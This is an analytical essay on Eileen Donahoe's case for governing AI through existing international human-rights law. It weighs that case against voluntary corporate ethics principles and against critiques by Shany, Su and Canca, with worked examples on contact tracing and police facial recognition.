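# Eileen Donahoe's case for governing AI by human-rights law, 2018 to 2025

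## Who Donahoe is and what the dispute was about in 2018

Eileen Donahoe, an American lawyer and former diplomat, argues that the basic principles for governing artificial intelligence already exist in international human-rights law, which governments have been negotiating and writing into their constitutions since 1948. In her view, AI calls only for new ways of applying rules.

The argument took shape in 2018, when many companies and expert groups were drafting their own AI principles. Donahoe stated it most fully the following spring in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a *Journal of Democracy* article she wrote with Megan MacDuffee Metzger, a Stanford researcher. Donahoe and Metzger (2019) held that the challenges of AI "do not require new normative principles" and that the urgent task was to apply the existing ones. They wanted AI governed by the human-rights framework, by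 which they meant the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties that followed it and a 2011 UN standard for business.

### The career behind the argument

Donahoe was once a technology litigator at Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley law firm. She holds a doctorate in ethics and social theory from a joint programme of the Graduate Theological Union and the University of California, Berkeley, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's biography, *Eileen Donahoe*. Her training in both law and philosophy matters a little here, because a call to use existing law in place of new ethics codes can sound like a lawyer's impatience with philosophy.

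Donahoe served as the first US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council from 2010 to 2013, according to the dates in RightsCon's conference biography, *Eileen Donahoe*. The Council is a Geneva body in which 47 elected states debate and pass resolutions on rights. In 2011 it endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and in 2012 it passed its first resolution on human rights on the internet, both of which Donahoe later used to support her argument. So she had watched governments agree on these texts at close range, and had some stake in their success.

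Donahoe then spent more than two years as director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch (Edwards, *Eileen Donahoe Joins State Department as Special Envoy, Coordinator for Digital Freedom*, 2023). By March 2018 she was running the Global Digital Policy Incubator, a Stanford programme on technology, democracy and rights; World Movement for Democracy's *Eileen Donahoe* (2018) lists her in that role. Governing AI by human-rights law was the programme's mission as much as its director's opinion. *Building Trust in AI* (Global Digital Policy Incubator, 2018), an event page, gives the organisers' aim as reinforcing existing human-rights law and leading the work of applying it in a digital setting.

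The White House appointed Donahoe Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom at the State Department, effective 5 September 2023, and she took leave from Stanford, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy* (2023). She held the post in the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025. As envoy she spoke for the US government, so her statements in that role are weak evidence of her personal views.

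She then returned to Stanford, where the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe* now lists her as co-founder and affiliated scholar of the Incubator. According to the World Economic Forum's 2025 biography, *Eileen Donahoe*, her current work and investments centre on AI alignment research (making AI systems act according to intended goals and values), AI assurance technologies (tools for checking that AI systems perform as they should) and new forms of governance.

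Donahoe has sat on a Microsoft advisory board on human rights and technology, and the 2019 article recommends Microsoft's human-rights assessments of its AI products as a model. The National Endowment for Democracy's biography of her does not date the board seat, so it may have come before or after the article.

### The legal instruments

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Paris on 10 December 1948. It lists rights that belong to every person, whatever their country or government, including the rights to life, privacy, free expression, fair legal process, work and an adequate standard of living. The states that voted for it announced a common standard but took on no treaty duties. Many international lawyers nevertheless regard parts of it as binding under customary law.

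The treaties followed in 1966, when the General Assembly adopted two covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. They legally bind only the states that ratify them. Of the two countries with the largest AI industries, the United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second. Lawyers call the Declaration and the two covenants together the International Bill of Human Rights.

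All three are addressed to governments. A state must not violate the rights of people in its territory, and it must also protect them from others who might, private companies included. A company is not a party to either covenant. That left a gap, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, or UNGPs, were the Council's attempt in 2011 to fill it. They have three parts:

1. States have a duty to protect people against human-rights abuses by businesses.
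2. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with the harm they are involved in.
3. Victims must have access to a remedy, through the courts or by other means.

The difference between "duty" in the first part and "responsibility" in the second is deliberate. A state's duty rests on law that already binds it, while a company's responsibility is soft law, a statement of what others expect of the company that creates no legal obligation. Donahoe and Metzger blur this distinction slightly when they write that firms have responsibilities to "respect and protect" rights, since the Guiding Principles leave protection to states.

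To meet its responsibility, a company is supposed to carry out human-rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, reducing and reporting the harm its business may do to people's rights. This may include a human-rights impact assessment, a study of how a particular product or policy may affect specific rights. Donahoe and Metzger add that under the Guiding Principles, firms are expected to consult the people affected and publish reports on what they find.

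### The precedent of 2012

All of this law is older than the modern AI industry, and most of it is older than the web. Donahoe answers the worry about its age with a 2012 resolution in which the Human Rights Council affirmed, by consensus, that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online".

The Council could have tried to write a charter of internet rights. It chose to declare that the existing rights applied and to leave the details for later. Donahoe, in *A Human Centric Approach to Internet Governance*, an undated essay from the Incubator years, calls this a "foundational moment" and recommends the same move for societies that run on algorithms. (The essay puts the resolution in June 2012. The Council's session opened that month, and the vote-free adoption came on 5 July.)

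The precedent shows that governments with very different politics will agree, at least on paper, to extend old rights to a new technology. China was a member of the Council at the time and let the text through. But that also suggests the sentence required little of anyone. A government can agree that free expression applies online and still disagree about which websites it may block, and a Council resolution is soft law, which is not legally binding.

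Donahoe acknowledges in the essay that applying existing human-rights doctrine in the digital realm "has not been a simple ...". Human-rights law places its main obligations on states within their own borders, while internet services cross borders by default, and the large platforms have become "quasi-sovereigns" with great influence over people's rights. Donahoe also admits that many technology companies still know little about human rights and that too few carry out serious impact assessments. These problems make the principle hard to apply, but Donahoe does not treat them as reasons to look for a different one.

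### The ethics principles of 2017 and 2018

Voluntary AI ethics principles are statements of values that a company or group writes and adopts for itself, with no outside body to enforce them. Donahoe and Metzger name several examples. The Asilomar AI Principles came from a January 2017 conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, brought together firms and non-profit groups. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, ran a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. Donahoe and Metzger also list OpenAI as a collaborative effort with other organisations.

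In early 2018, Microsoft published *The Future Computed*, which set out principles such as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. *Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the New York research institute Data & Society, treats that document as typical of a focus on ethics instead of human rights. Looking back on the period, the London policy institute Chatham House also found that people working on AI governance had, with some exceptions, overlooked human rights as an existing baseline.

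In her essay, Donahoe attributes this to well-meaning people who did not know the language of human rights. That explanation fits some drafters better than others. Under one of the Asilomar principles, AI systems should be compatible with human dignity, rights and freedoms, and the IEEE initiative put human rights first among the general principles in its December 2017 draft. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of what drafters did with rights after mentioning them, and Google is the best example.

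In the spring of 2018 Google's own staff were protesting against Project Maven, a contract to develop AI that would analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense. The company decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of AI principles. McGregor and Ng (2018), in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, set out the contents. There were seven aims:

- be socially beneficial
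- avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias
- be built and tested for safety
- be accountable to people
- incorporate privacy design principles
- uphold high standards of scientific excellence
- be available for uses that accord with these principles

Google also listed four things it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google therefore did include human rights, as a limit on what it would pursue.

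McGregor and Ng thought Google's promise was too narrow because it covered a technology's purpose but not its effects. The UN Guiding Principles cover both, and a hiring tool can discriminate even if no one intended it to. McGregor and Ng also found that Google didn't explain how an injured person could bring a claim or provide for impact assessments or independent review. Google promised "appropriate" human control without explaining who would decide what was appropriate.

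They also objected to Google's plan to proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". They argued that a company cannot sacrifice some people's rights to benefit others. This is a little too strong, because human-rights law allows restrictions on many rights, including privacy, if they pass the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. But those tests include checking whether a less intrusive option would work, which Google's formula did not require.

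McGregor directed a University of Essex project on human rights and big data, and Donahoe sat on its advisory board, so their views were not wholly independent. But the view had wider support. United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* listed a series of reports on AI and human rights from the second half of 2018, by the UN's expert on free expression, the campaign group Access Now and others.

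Amnesty International pointed out in *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) that Google's AI principles had not stopped Project Dragonfly, the company's plan for a censored search engine in China, and that pressure from employees and campaigners seemed to have done more. Google had started Dragonfly in 2017, before it wrote the principles, so the fair criticism is that they did not end the project once they were in place. Amnesty also cited Google's ethics oversight group, which the company announced in March 2019 and dissolved little more than a week later.

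Jamila Smith-Loud, a Google researcher, also acknowledged the difficulty at a Stanford conference that April, saying that putting the principles "into practice was the hardest question" (The Stanford Daily, *Conference focuses on responsible use of artificial intelligence, private sector practices*, 2019). Kathy Baxter of the software company Salesforce described an industry survey in which 90 percent of respondents had created ethical tools and 57 percent had used them.

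In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped the list of things it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, explained the new approach in a blog post that referred to global competition over AI. The new text replaces a flat promise on international law and human rights with a statement that human oversight and due diligence should align with them. Google did not need anyone else's agreement to make the change, which closely illustrates Donahoe's worry about voluntary principles. The change is also awkward for her case, because one of the dropped promises cited human-rights law, and that had not made it any harder to withdraw.

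### Donahoe's main statements on AI

Donahoe spoke about AI as the head of a Stanford programme, as a co-author and as a US official, and her role at the time affects how far a remark can be taken as her own view. Readers may also associate her with work that her colleagues wrote. For example, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2020) is a review by Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, who thank Donahoe for her help, but she is not an author.

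- **11 June 2018, as executive director of the Incubator.** Donahoe moderated a conversation on AI and human rights between Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, listed in the Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Human-Centered AI Program and Schedule* (2018).
- **April 2019, as executive director and co-author.** The *Journal of Democracy* published the article with Metzger. The two also wrote a shorter version for a blog, which Democracy Digest's *Reconciling artificial intelligence and human rights* (2019) summarises.
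- **16 April 2019, as executive director.** Donahoe moderated a discussion between Michelle Bachelet, the next High Commissioner, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, at the conference recorded in the Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Human-Centered AI* (2019).
- **Undated, as executive director.** The essay on internet governance is the clearest statement under Donahoe's name alone.
- **April 2020, as head of a partner organisation.** In the Global Digital Policy Incubator's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, the announcement of the review, Donahoe urged governments to build human-rights principles into their AI strategies from the outset.
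- **11 June 2020, as executive director.** In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights* (2020), Donahoe said that governments' existing commitments "already provide the normative foundation" for assessing AI. She also warned that authoritarian-leaning governments, China above all, would gladly be rid of the human-rights framework.
- **September 2023, as incoming Special Envoy.** Donahoe named AI governance among the things at stake in the new job, in the Freeman Spogli Institute's announcement.
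- **February 2024, as Special Envoy.** Donahoe moderated a Stanford panel on generative AI after a speech by Volker Türk, by then the High Commissioner, an event covered in The Stanford Daily's *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* (2024).
- **February 2026, as a Stanford scholar and managing partner of Sympatico Ventures.** Donahoe and Komaitis (2026), in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*, advised governments to keep control of AI through open technical standards and public purchasing. They made that case without appealing to human-rights law.

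## The case for existing rights and the case for ethics principles

Donahoe and Metzger described the ethics principles of 2017 and 2018 as "valuable efforts" and gave companies credit for clarifying their own commitments. But they objected that ethics statements "lack normative sway over entities that took no part in drafting them". A rival firm or a foreign police force, for example, can ignore Google's AI principles without breaking any commitment of its own.

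They also thought each effort dealt with only part of the problem, and that none had won broad agreement among governments, companies and campaigners. They wanted one framework for everybody, and argued that four features qualified the human-rights framework.

### The four advantages

Human-rights law puts the human person at the centre, so anyone who uses it to assess an AI system has to ask what the system does to people and their rights. This is the least distinctive of the four claims, since an ethics code can put people first just as easily. But under human-rights law each person holds the rights individually, so a benefit to a million users does not automatically excuse a serious harm to one.

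It covers the main concerns about AI, both the harms themselves and the procedures for challenging them. Most of the article's detail is here.

Human-rights law defines roles for governments and companies through the treaties and the Guiding Principles. A company can promise good behaviour in its own principles but cannot use them to impose duties on governments.

Finally, human-rights law is recognized worldwide, and a state that ignores it risks censure from others. Donahoe and Metzger admitted that states interpret and implement it "in vastly different ways" and that none complies fully, but they thought it still had a legitimacy that no new ethics code could match.

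### Matching rights to harms

To support the claim about coverage, Donahoe and Metzger went through the Universal Declaration and paired its articles with worries about AI.

| Articles | Rights | AI concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Non-discrimination | Biased data and unfair automated decisions |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Autonomous weapons beyond human control |
| 8 to 11 | Remedy and due process | Opaque decisions for which nobody answers |
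| 12 | Privacy | Collection and use of personal data |
| 19 | Expression and information | Algorithms that remove content or choose what users see |
| 20 and 21 | Assembly, association and political participation | Effects on civic groups and elections |
| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Workers who lose their jobs to AI |

The case for existing rights is most convincing on bias. Chatham House describes an AI tool that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get specialised care. It predicted future healthcare costs and treated them as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on black patients, so the tool referred them less often than white patients, even though nobody had programmed it to consider race. Human-rights lawyers already call this indirect discrimination, which means treating everyone the same in a way that disadvantages a protected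 group without an objective justification.

An ethics code that promises "fairness" offers much less guidance. Philip Alston, a human-rights lawyer quoted by Chatham House, complained that in ethics "it's mine against yours", with each side defining fairness for itself. The legal scholar Anna Su considers settled definitions the law's biggest advantage over ethics codes. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022), she cites a computer scientist's count of at least 21 definitions of fairness and argues that decades of court rulings and campaigning have narrowed the range.

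Existing human-rights law does not provide a single definition of fairness. The designers of an algorithm that predicts which offenders will commit another crime could make its error rates equal for black and white defendants, or they could make a given score mean the same risk for both. If the two groups reoffend at different recorded rates, the designers generally cannot do both, and the Universal Declaration does not specify which to choose.

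Due process is also a good match. Su recounts how Arkansas introduced an algorithm that sharply cut nursing care for severely disabled people, leaving some for hours without food or a toilet. A court stopped the state from using it. The wrong is easy to recognise under Articles 8 to 11, though the court applied American law.

The right to free expression has at least led to practical advice on curated information. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, urged platforms to explain how AI selects what users see and to let them opt out. Donahoe and Metzger noted that Twitter had recently let its users do so.

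The match with lost jobs is the weakest. Article 23 includes protection against unemployment, but it doesn't determine whether a government should slow automation, retrain workers or pay them benefits. Donahoe and Metzger claimed only that these rights "can guide governance decisions".

Donahoe's own emphasis is narrower than the table's. She told Stanford HAI in 2020 that she focused on civil and political rights, and that privacy was the "foundational right" at risk. People who know they are being tracked become careful about what they say, where they go and whom they meet, so a loss of privacy also damages free expression, assembly and association.

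### The political argument

Donahoe and Metzger also made a political argument, which would hold even if the existing human-rights framework were mediocre. They thought governments negotiating a new global framework for AI were unlikely to include every commitment in the old one. They also thought authoritarian governments might welcome a shift away from human-rights norms in digital matters, and that democracies should "vehemently resist" it.

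Some evidence now supports the forecast. Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, held four rounds of consultations with specialists while writing a proposal for new AI rights. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, reports broad agreement among them that a global treaty was unlikely, and that governments would probably dilute any treaty they did adopt. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI provides further evidence. Its drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights but, participants told Shany, dropped the idea because agreement did not seem politically feasible. If a process led by European democracies could not produce such a list, a worldwide process would probably have even more difficulty.

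But governments can weaken old rights without replacing them. Keeping the old texts protects their wording but doesn't end the dispute over what they mean. In *Top Technology Policy Priorities for the New Administration*, a paper from early 2021, Donahoe complained that "absurd declarations of support" for China's repressive use of technology in Xinjiang and Hong Kong had succeeded in the Human Rights Council, the same body that passed the 2012 internet resolution.

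### Shany's case for new rights

Shany shares the gloomy forecast and still wants new rights. He proposes seven:

- access to AI systems
- protection from AI's harms to privacy
- freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness
- transparency and explanation
- freedom from algorithmic manipulation
- a human decision and human contact
- accountability for harm

Several of these expand on existing rights, and Shany presents the list as a complement to current law. He disagrees with Donahoe and Metzger's claim that AI requires no new normative principles, arguing that current law leaves some important interests unprotected. For example, a defendant can demand reasons from a court, but human-rights law contains no general right to an explanation from a private company whose algorithm rejected a job application.

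Shany's best example is the right to a human decision. Existing law protects it in parts of the legal process, and might protect it where treatment by a machine is humiliating. Shany would extend it to other important decisions, such as those on welfare, credit and medical treatment. Even an accurate and unbiased system could violate this right, because the person affected might reasonably want someone who can understand them to decide. It is hard to derive this right from the rights to privacy or non-discrimination without stretching them. Shany warns that judges and experts who stretch old rights create "mega-rights" with no clear limits and provoke a political backlash.

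Many human-rights advocates resist proposals for new rights because they fear "rights inflation", in which each addition slightly devalues all rights. They also worry that asking for a new right would concede that existing ones do not apply, which would help defendants until the new right is adopted. Some of the specialists Shany consulted preferred to build gradually on existing law.

Shany proposes to get around the political problem by starting with soft law. He points out that the Universal Declaration was itself non-binding, and that people began work on it during the Second World War, when global agreement looked remote. The treaties came later. But Shany would let professional associations, campaigners or universities adopt the first version, which would then start with the weakness that Donahoe and Metzger found in ethics statements, because it would have no authority over anyone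 outside the group that wrote it. Shany partly accepts this, and wants democratic bodies to settle the final content.

### Whether the rights are universal

Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration in 1948, eight abstained and none opposed it. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Many more countries have since joined the human rights treaties, so the objection that they had no say is weaker than it was, and the objection based on present practice is more serious.

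In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse compares the right to privacy in the three largest regulatory powers. The European Union treats data protection as a fundamental right. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. China passed a personal-information law in 2021 that is worded much like the European one, but it gives way to "national security" and "social stability", which Risse takes to mean the needs of the Communist Party. What Article 12 requires of a company's AI products therefore differs among the three.

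Democracies also disagree among themselves. In the 2021 paper, Donahoe wrote that "competing assessments" of what human rights require online had eroded trust between allies. The year before, the EU's highest court had struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States because it found American safeguards inadequate. Donahoe proposed a formal process for resolving such conflicts, which was sensible but also a large concession, because her case rests partly on global consensus.

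Ethics principles are no less open to the charge of Western bias. Su cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines that found none from Africa or Latin America. She also argues that human rights have gained acceptance outside the West because regional and national courts have adapted them to local conditions.

The consensus on human rights is real, but weaker than Donahoe and Metzger suggested. It gives critics a standard that a government has already accepted in public, but it does not supply agreed rules for AI. China's first national statement on AI ethics refers to respect for human rights, for example, and a Uyghur activist can quote that back at Beijing, which nobody could do with Google's principles.

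### Su's warning about co-optation

Su supports a role for human-rights law and thinks it better than corporate ethics, but she worries about what happens when companies take it up. A company needs something to measure to show that it respects rights, so it adopts indicators and hires auditors. Passing the audit then becomes the goal, and an argument about what people are owed turns into a technical exercise that the company largely runs itself.

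Su gives the example of Facebook in Myanmar. UN investigators had concluded that the company played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority. Facebook commissioned an outside human-rights impact assessment which, by Su's account, found that the company had not caused or contributed to any human-rights harm there. Two researchers later judged that the assessors had not adequately examined the most important effects. Facebook did concede when it published the assessment that it had not done enough to prevent incitement, but it had chosen the assessor and set the terms.

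Su's other example is the Bisha mine in Eritrea, whose Canadian owner had a policy based on the UN Guiding Principles. An auditor reported in 2015 that the risk of child labour there was remote. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue the owner in Canadian courts. The example shows that a clean finding on one abuse is little evidence about others, but it proves less than Su suggests, because child labour and torture are different abuses and the court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

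This criticism applies directly to Donahoe and Metzger, who recommend such assessments. Su fears that a company could even use its paperwork as a defence against the people it had harmed, and that a system of this kind may be "as weak as relying on self-adopted ethics codes". Such a system also leaves out the question of whether anyone should build the product at all. The criticism means that human-rights language alone does not make a company's promises more serious, but it does not make ethics codes more attractive, because companies can use those for show even more easily.

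Su sees a related problem with putting the individual at the centre. A person can use the right to privacy to challenge police who scan faces in a crowd, as a claimant in Britain successfully did. But that case did not address the wider trade in personal data that makes such tools cheap and common. Su does not think this problem is inevitable, and points to Canadian regulators who in 2021 condemned the facial-recognition company Clearview AI for the mass surveillance of Canadians.

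### Canca's objection that rights conflict

The philosopher Cansu Canca made a more basic objection in a July 2019 article for United Nations University. She criticized a Harvard report on AI and human rights that Donahoe and Metzger also cite.

Canca accepts that the Universal Declaration is widely agreed on, but says that ethics is too if everyone keeps to generalities, since nobody is against health or justice. The difficulty begins when two good things conflict, as in her example of AI that diagnoses disease. Better diagnosis serves the right to life and several other rights, but building the system requires large amounts of patient data, which threatens the right to privacy.

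If engineers can protect the data fully, there is no dilemma, and using it is acceptable under any ethical theory. But if they cannot, and patients are dying while they try, Canca says that the Declaration leads to "a dead end", because it lists both rights without ranking them. National laws may settle the matter, but they differ from country to country, so the claim to universality fails.

She argues that moral philosophy at least offers ways to continue the analysis. A utilitarian would look for the policy that does the least harm overall. A Kantian, who holds that nobody may use a person merely as a means, would ask what consent requires when the records no longer include names. A social justice theorist would ask which groups gain and which bear the risk.

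Canca is right that a list of rights cannot resolve a conflict between them, but she overstates when she says that the Declaration gives no guidance. Article 29 permits limits on rights only if the law sets them out, and only for purposes such as protecting the rights of others or the general welfare. Courts and UN bodies have since built detailed tests on that idea. Her alternatives also conflict with one another. A utilitarian might release the records while a Kantian refused, so a hospital would still have to choose between the two theories.

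### The tests, applied to contact tracing

Donahoe addressed the problem of conflict in the 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, during the coronavirus pandemic. She said many situations require trade-offs, and gave digital contact tracing as an example. Many people would support a tracing system used only to slow the virus, but would oppose it if their data also went to the police or immigration authorities. "The key principles here are necessity, proportionality, and legality," she said.

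The interviewer explained these in his own words and, where legality should have been, asked whether the government's goal was legitimate. Lawyers treat that as a separate requirement, so there are four things to check:

1. **Legality.** A clear and public law authorises the restriction.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction serves a purpose that human-rights law accepts, such as public health.
3. **Necessity.** The measure helps to achieve that aim, and no less intrusive measure would do the job.
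4. **Proportionality.** The harm to rights is not excessive for the benefit gained.

The tests do not apply to absolute rights, such as the freedom to hold an opinion, which a government may not trade away for any benefit.

A typical tracing app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. When a user tested positive, the system warned the people whose phones had been close by.

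Legality gives the clearest answers. A 2020 United Nations report on privacy in the pandemic said that a state must have a law explicitly providing for pandemic surveillance, with detailed safeguards. A government that launched a contact-tracing app with only a press release would fail this test, however good its intentions, but it could fix the problem by passing a law. Singapore had assured the public that it would use its app's data only for contact tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The next month its parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes. After that, anyone who objected to police use had to argue on grounds other than legality.

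The legitimate-aim test requires a separate justification for each use of contact-tracing data. Public health and catching murderers are both legitimate aims, but the police cannot rely on the health ministry's justification. This addresses most of Donahoe's example, because evidence that tracing slows a virus does not justify giving the same records to immigration officers.

Whether a surveillance measure is necessary is partly a question of fact. An app that few people install will not slow an epidemic, and trust affects how many install it. *Analyzing the Human Rights Impact of Increased Digital Public Health Surveillance (2020)* argues that past abuses of surveillance erode the trust that such systems depend on. Giving police access to an app's data can therefore make the app less useful for health as well as more intrusive.

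The test also requires governments to look for a less intrusive alternative. *The Human Rights Challenges of Digital COVID-19 Surveillance* discusses a debate among European developers over whether a central server or each phone should work out who had been exposed. If both designs slow the virus equally well, the central one fails the test, because it collects more data for no extra benefit. But if the central server also helps officials spot new outbreaks, the government has to decide how much privacy that help is worth, because the test only rules out options that are worse for privacy and no better for health.

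That choice depends on the principle of proportionality, which also sets some firm limits. According to ICNL's *COVID 19 the Surveillance Pandemic*, emergency measures must be narrow in duration, area and scope, so a government that kept records of everyone's contacts indefinitely would fail the test. Participants in a debate reported in Universal Rights Group's *Contact Tracing and challenges to privacy* feared that officials might later use such records to profile activists or monitor journalists.

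Beyond such limits, the test requires a moral judgment. Bassan (2022) used its last step to compare tracing apps with traditional contact tracing and with a general stay-at-home order. An app reduces its users' privacy somewhat, while a stay-at-home order restricts nearly everyone's freedom of movement. Ranking them means deciding how much privacy to give up for how much freedom of movement, and how many infections would justify either measure. An app also burdens some people more than others. A migrant without papers may stop seeing a doctor because of it, while a citizen with nothing to hide may barely notice it.

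Human-rights law also requires states to protect life and health in a pandemic, so doing nothing is not a neutral option. But McGregor (2022) observes in *Regulating Digital and AI Technologies* that the law gives only "partial direction" on how to protect them. Some concerns about contact-tracing apps are also hard to express as restrictions on privacy. Pila (2020) argues in *Covid-19 and Contact Tracing* that the apps also affected people's sense of moral responsibility and community, which a court would struggle to weigh.

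Donahoe has acknowledged that reasonable governments apply the tests differently. In 2021 she proposed a process for settling disputes between the United States and Europe, which was meant to cover how to apply necessity and proportionality. New rights would not remove the difficulty, because Shany would subject most of his seven proposed rights to the same tests.

The tests also apply to Canca's medical example, and they sometimes settle the question early. Chatham House notes a 2017 finding that a British health trust had shared the records of 1.6 million patients with Google's DeepMind without adequate consent. That arrangement fails the legality test, so no one has to weigh privacy against lives. The choice is harder when a hospital has a proper legal basis, strong safeguards and no other data that would work as well, while patients die waiting for the system, as in Canca's hard case.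 Human-rights law has ruled out the careless and abusive options, but the people in charge still have to decide whether to use the records, and they will need moral reasons for their decision.

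## Whether human-rights law binds AI companies more than an ethics code does

No AI company is a party to a human-rights treaty, and the UN Guiding Principles, which do cover companies, are not legally binding. The human-rights framework therefore seems to leave an AI company about as free as its own ethics code would.

Donahoe and Metzger overstated companies' obligations by saying they should "protect" human rights as well as "respect" them. But they recognized that companies did not yet face the "clear consequences for failures to comply" that they wanted, and thought states and international bodies still had to create them.

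The best defense of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights is that companies did not write them and cannot rewrite them. Google dropped its promise on weapons without asking anyone, but it cannot drop the UN's expectation that companies help the people they harm, and its critics can keep citing that expectation. States have a binding duty to protect people, and meeting it usually requires passing and enforcing laws. Human-rights law can therefore bind companies through states, provided that states pass and enforce those laws.

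### What companies should do under the UNGPs

A company should publish a policy that commits it to respecting human rights, carry out due diligence, and check whether the steps it takes work. If the company has caused or contributed to harm, it should also help provide a remedy, such as compensation or a corrected decision.

How much a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. An employer whose biased software rejects qualified women causes discrimination. A firm that sells the software, knowing about the bias, probably contributes to it. If a customer misuses a sound product against the seller's terms, the seller is only linked to the harm. It should use whatever leverage it has over the customer but does not have to provide the remedy itself. A speaker at a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025) described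 sorting a company's possible responses this way, by how closely it is connected to a risk and how much influence it has.

Many of the largest AI developers have committed themselves to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), according to Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, which is otherwise harsh about the industry. Erica Moret of Microsoft told the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum that her company and many of its peers treat the UNGPs as a baseline (IGF, *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action*, session transcript, 2025). She added that Microsoft also has its own AI principles and an internal standard that its teams must follow. A Microsoft engineer probably works with that standard far more than with anything the UN has endorsed, so a company's own code can matter a good deal in practice.

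### A police force buys facial recognition

In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at Stanford, in a conversation Donahoe moderated, that the company had refused to sell facial-recognition technology to a California law-enforcement agency. According to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters story, the agency wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras so that officers could scan the face of anyone they pulled over and check it against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that police would hold a disproportionate number of innocent women and minorities for questioning, because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

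Suppose that Microsoft had agreed, and that an officer had then detained an innocent driver because of a false match.

| Party | What it owes the driver | Who can enforce this |
|---|---|---|
| Police force | A legal duty not to detain people arbitrarily, discriminate against them or invade their privacy without justification | Courts, mostly under national law |
| National government | A legal duty to protect people from abuses by companies and to provide a remedy | UN bodies can criticise; courts can seldom order a new law |
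| Microsoft | A soft-law responsibility to assess and reduce the risk, and to help repair harm it contributed to | Nobody, unless national law creates a claim |

The driver's best claim is against the police. In the United States that claim would rest on the Constitution and civil-rights statutes, because the country declared when it ratified the covenant on civil and political rights that the covenant's terms would not be directly enforceable in American courts. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false match, sued the city and its police but not the software's supplier, and settled in 2024.

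The government's duty to protect the driver is binding law, but enforcement is weak. The UN Human Rights Committee reviews the American record every few years and can recommend a law on facial recognition, but Congress can ignore the recommendation. The committee cannot hear the driver's own complaint, because the United States has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints.

The driver has little recourse against Microsoft beyond a complaints office. Each government that follows the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must run one. Those guidelines have included the UNGPs' standard since 2011. The American office, in the State Department, can offer to mediate, but the company can decline, and the office cannot order it to pay anything. Even this weak remedy is more than most ethics codes provide.

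Human-rights law is better enforced where courts apply it directly. In 2020 the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Among other failings, the force had not properly checked the software for bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not excuse the police. The ruling put no duty on the manufacturer, but a firm that wants to sell to British police now has a good reason to let them test its product. At the 2025 forum, Ernst Noorman, the Dutch cyber ambassador, urged governments to apply similar pressure by using their purchasing to make companies respect rights.

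Microsoft's refusal shows that a company can act on human rights without a court order. Smith said it had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, an American non-profit, rated not free, because the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. The company's fairness principle would probably have been enough to justify the California decision. None of its AI principles deals as plainly with assembly, so human rights added a ground for refusing in the foreign case.

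But Microsoft also sold the technology to an American prison, after deciding that the setting was limited and that safety would improve. Prisoners, who can hardly avoid the cameras, might have disagreed. Microsoft would not name the customers it had turned down, and Smith did not name the prison, so outsiders could not check the company's reasoning in any of these cases.

One company's refusal also does not stop a police force from buying elsewhere. Smith warned of a "race to the bottom" and asked for regulation. In June 2020 he promised that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The pledge was voluntary, despite its reference to human rights, and five years later Congress had still not passed the law. Washington State passed a law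 in 2020 that made public agencies test such systems for racial bias and set up ways to hold them accountable, according to Stanford HAI, though civil-rights groups thought it too weak.

### Borders and "quasi-sovereigns"

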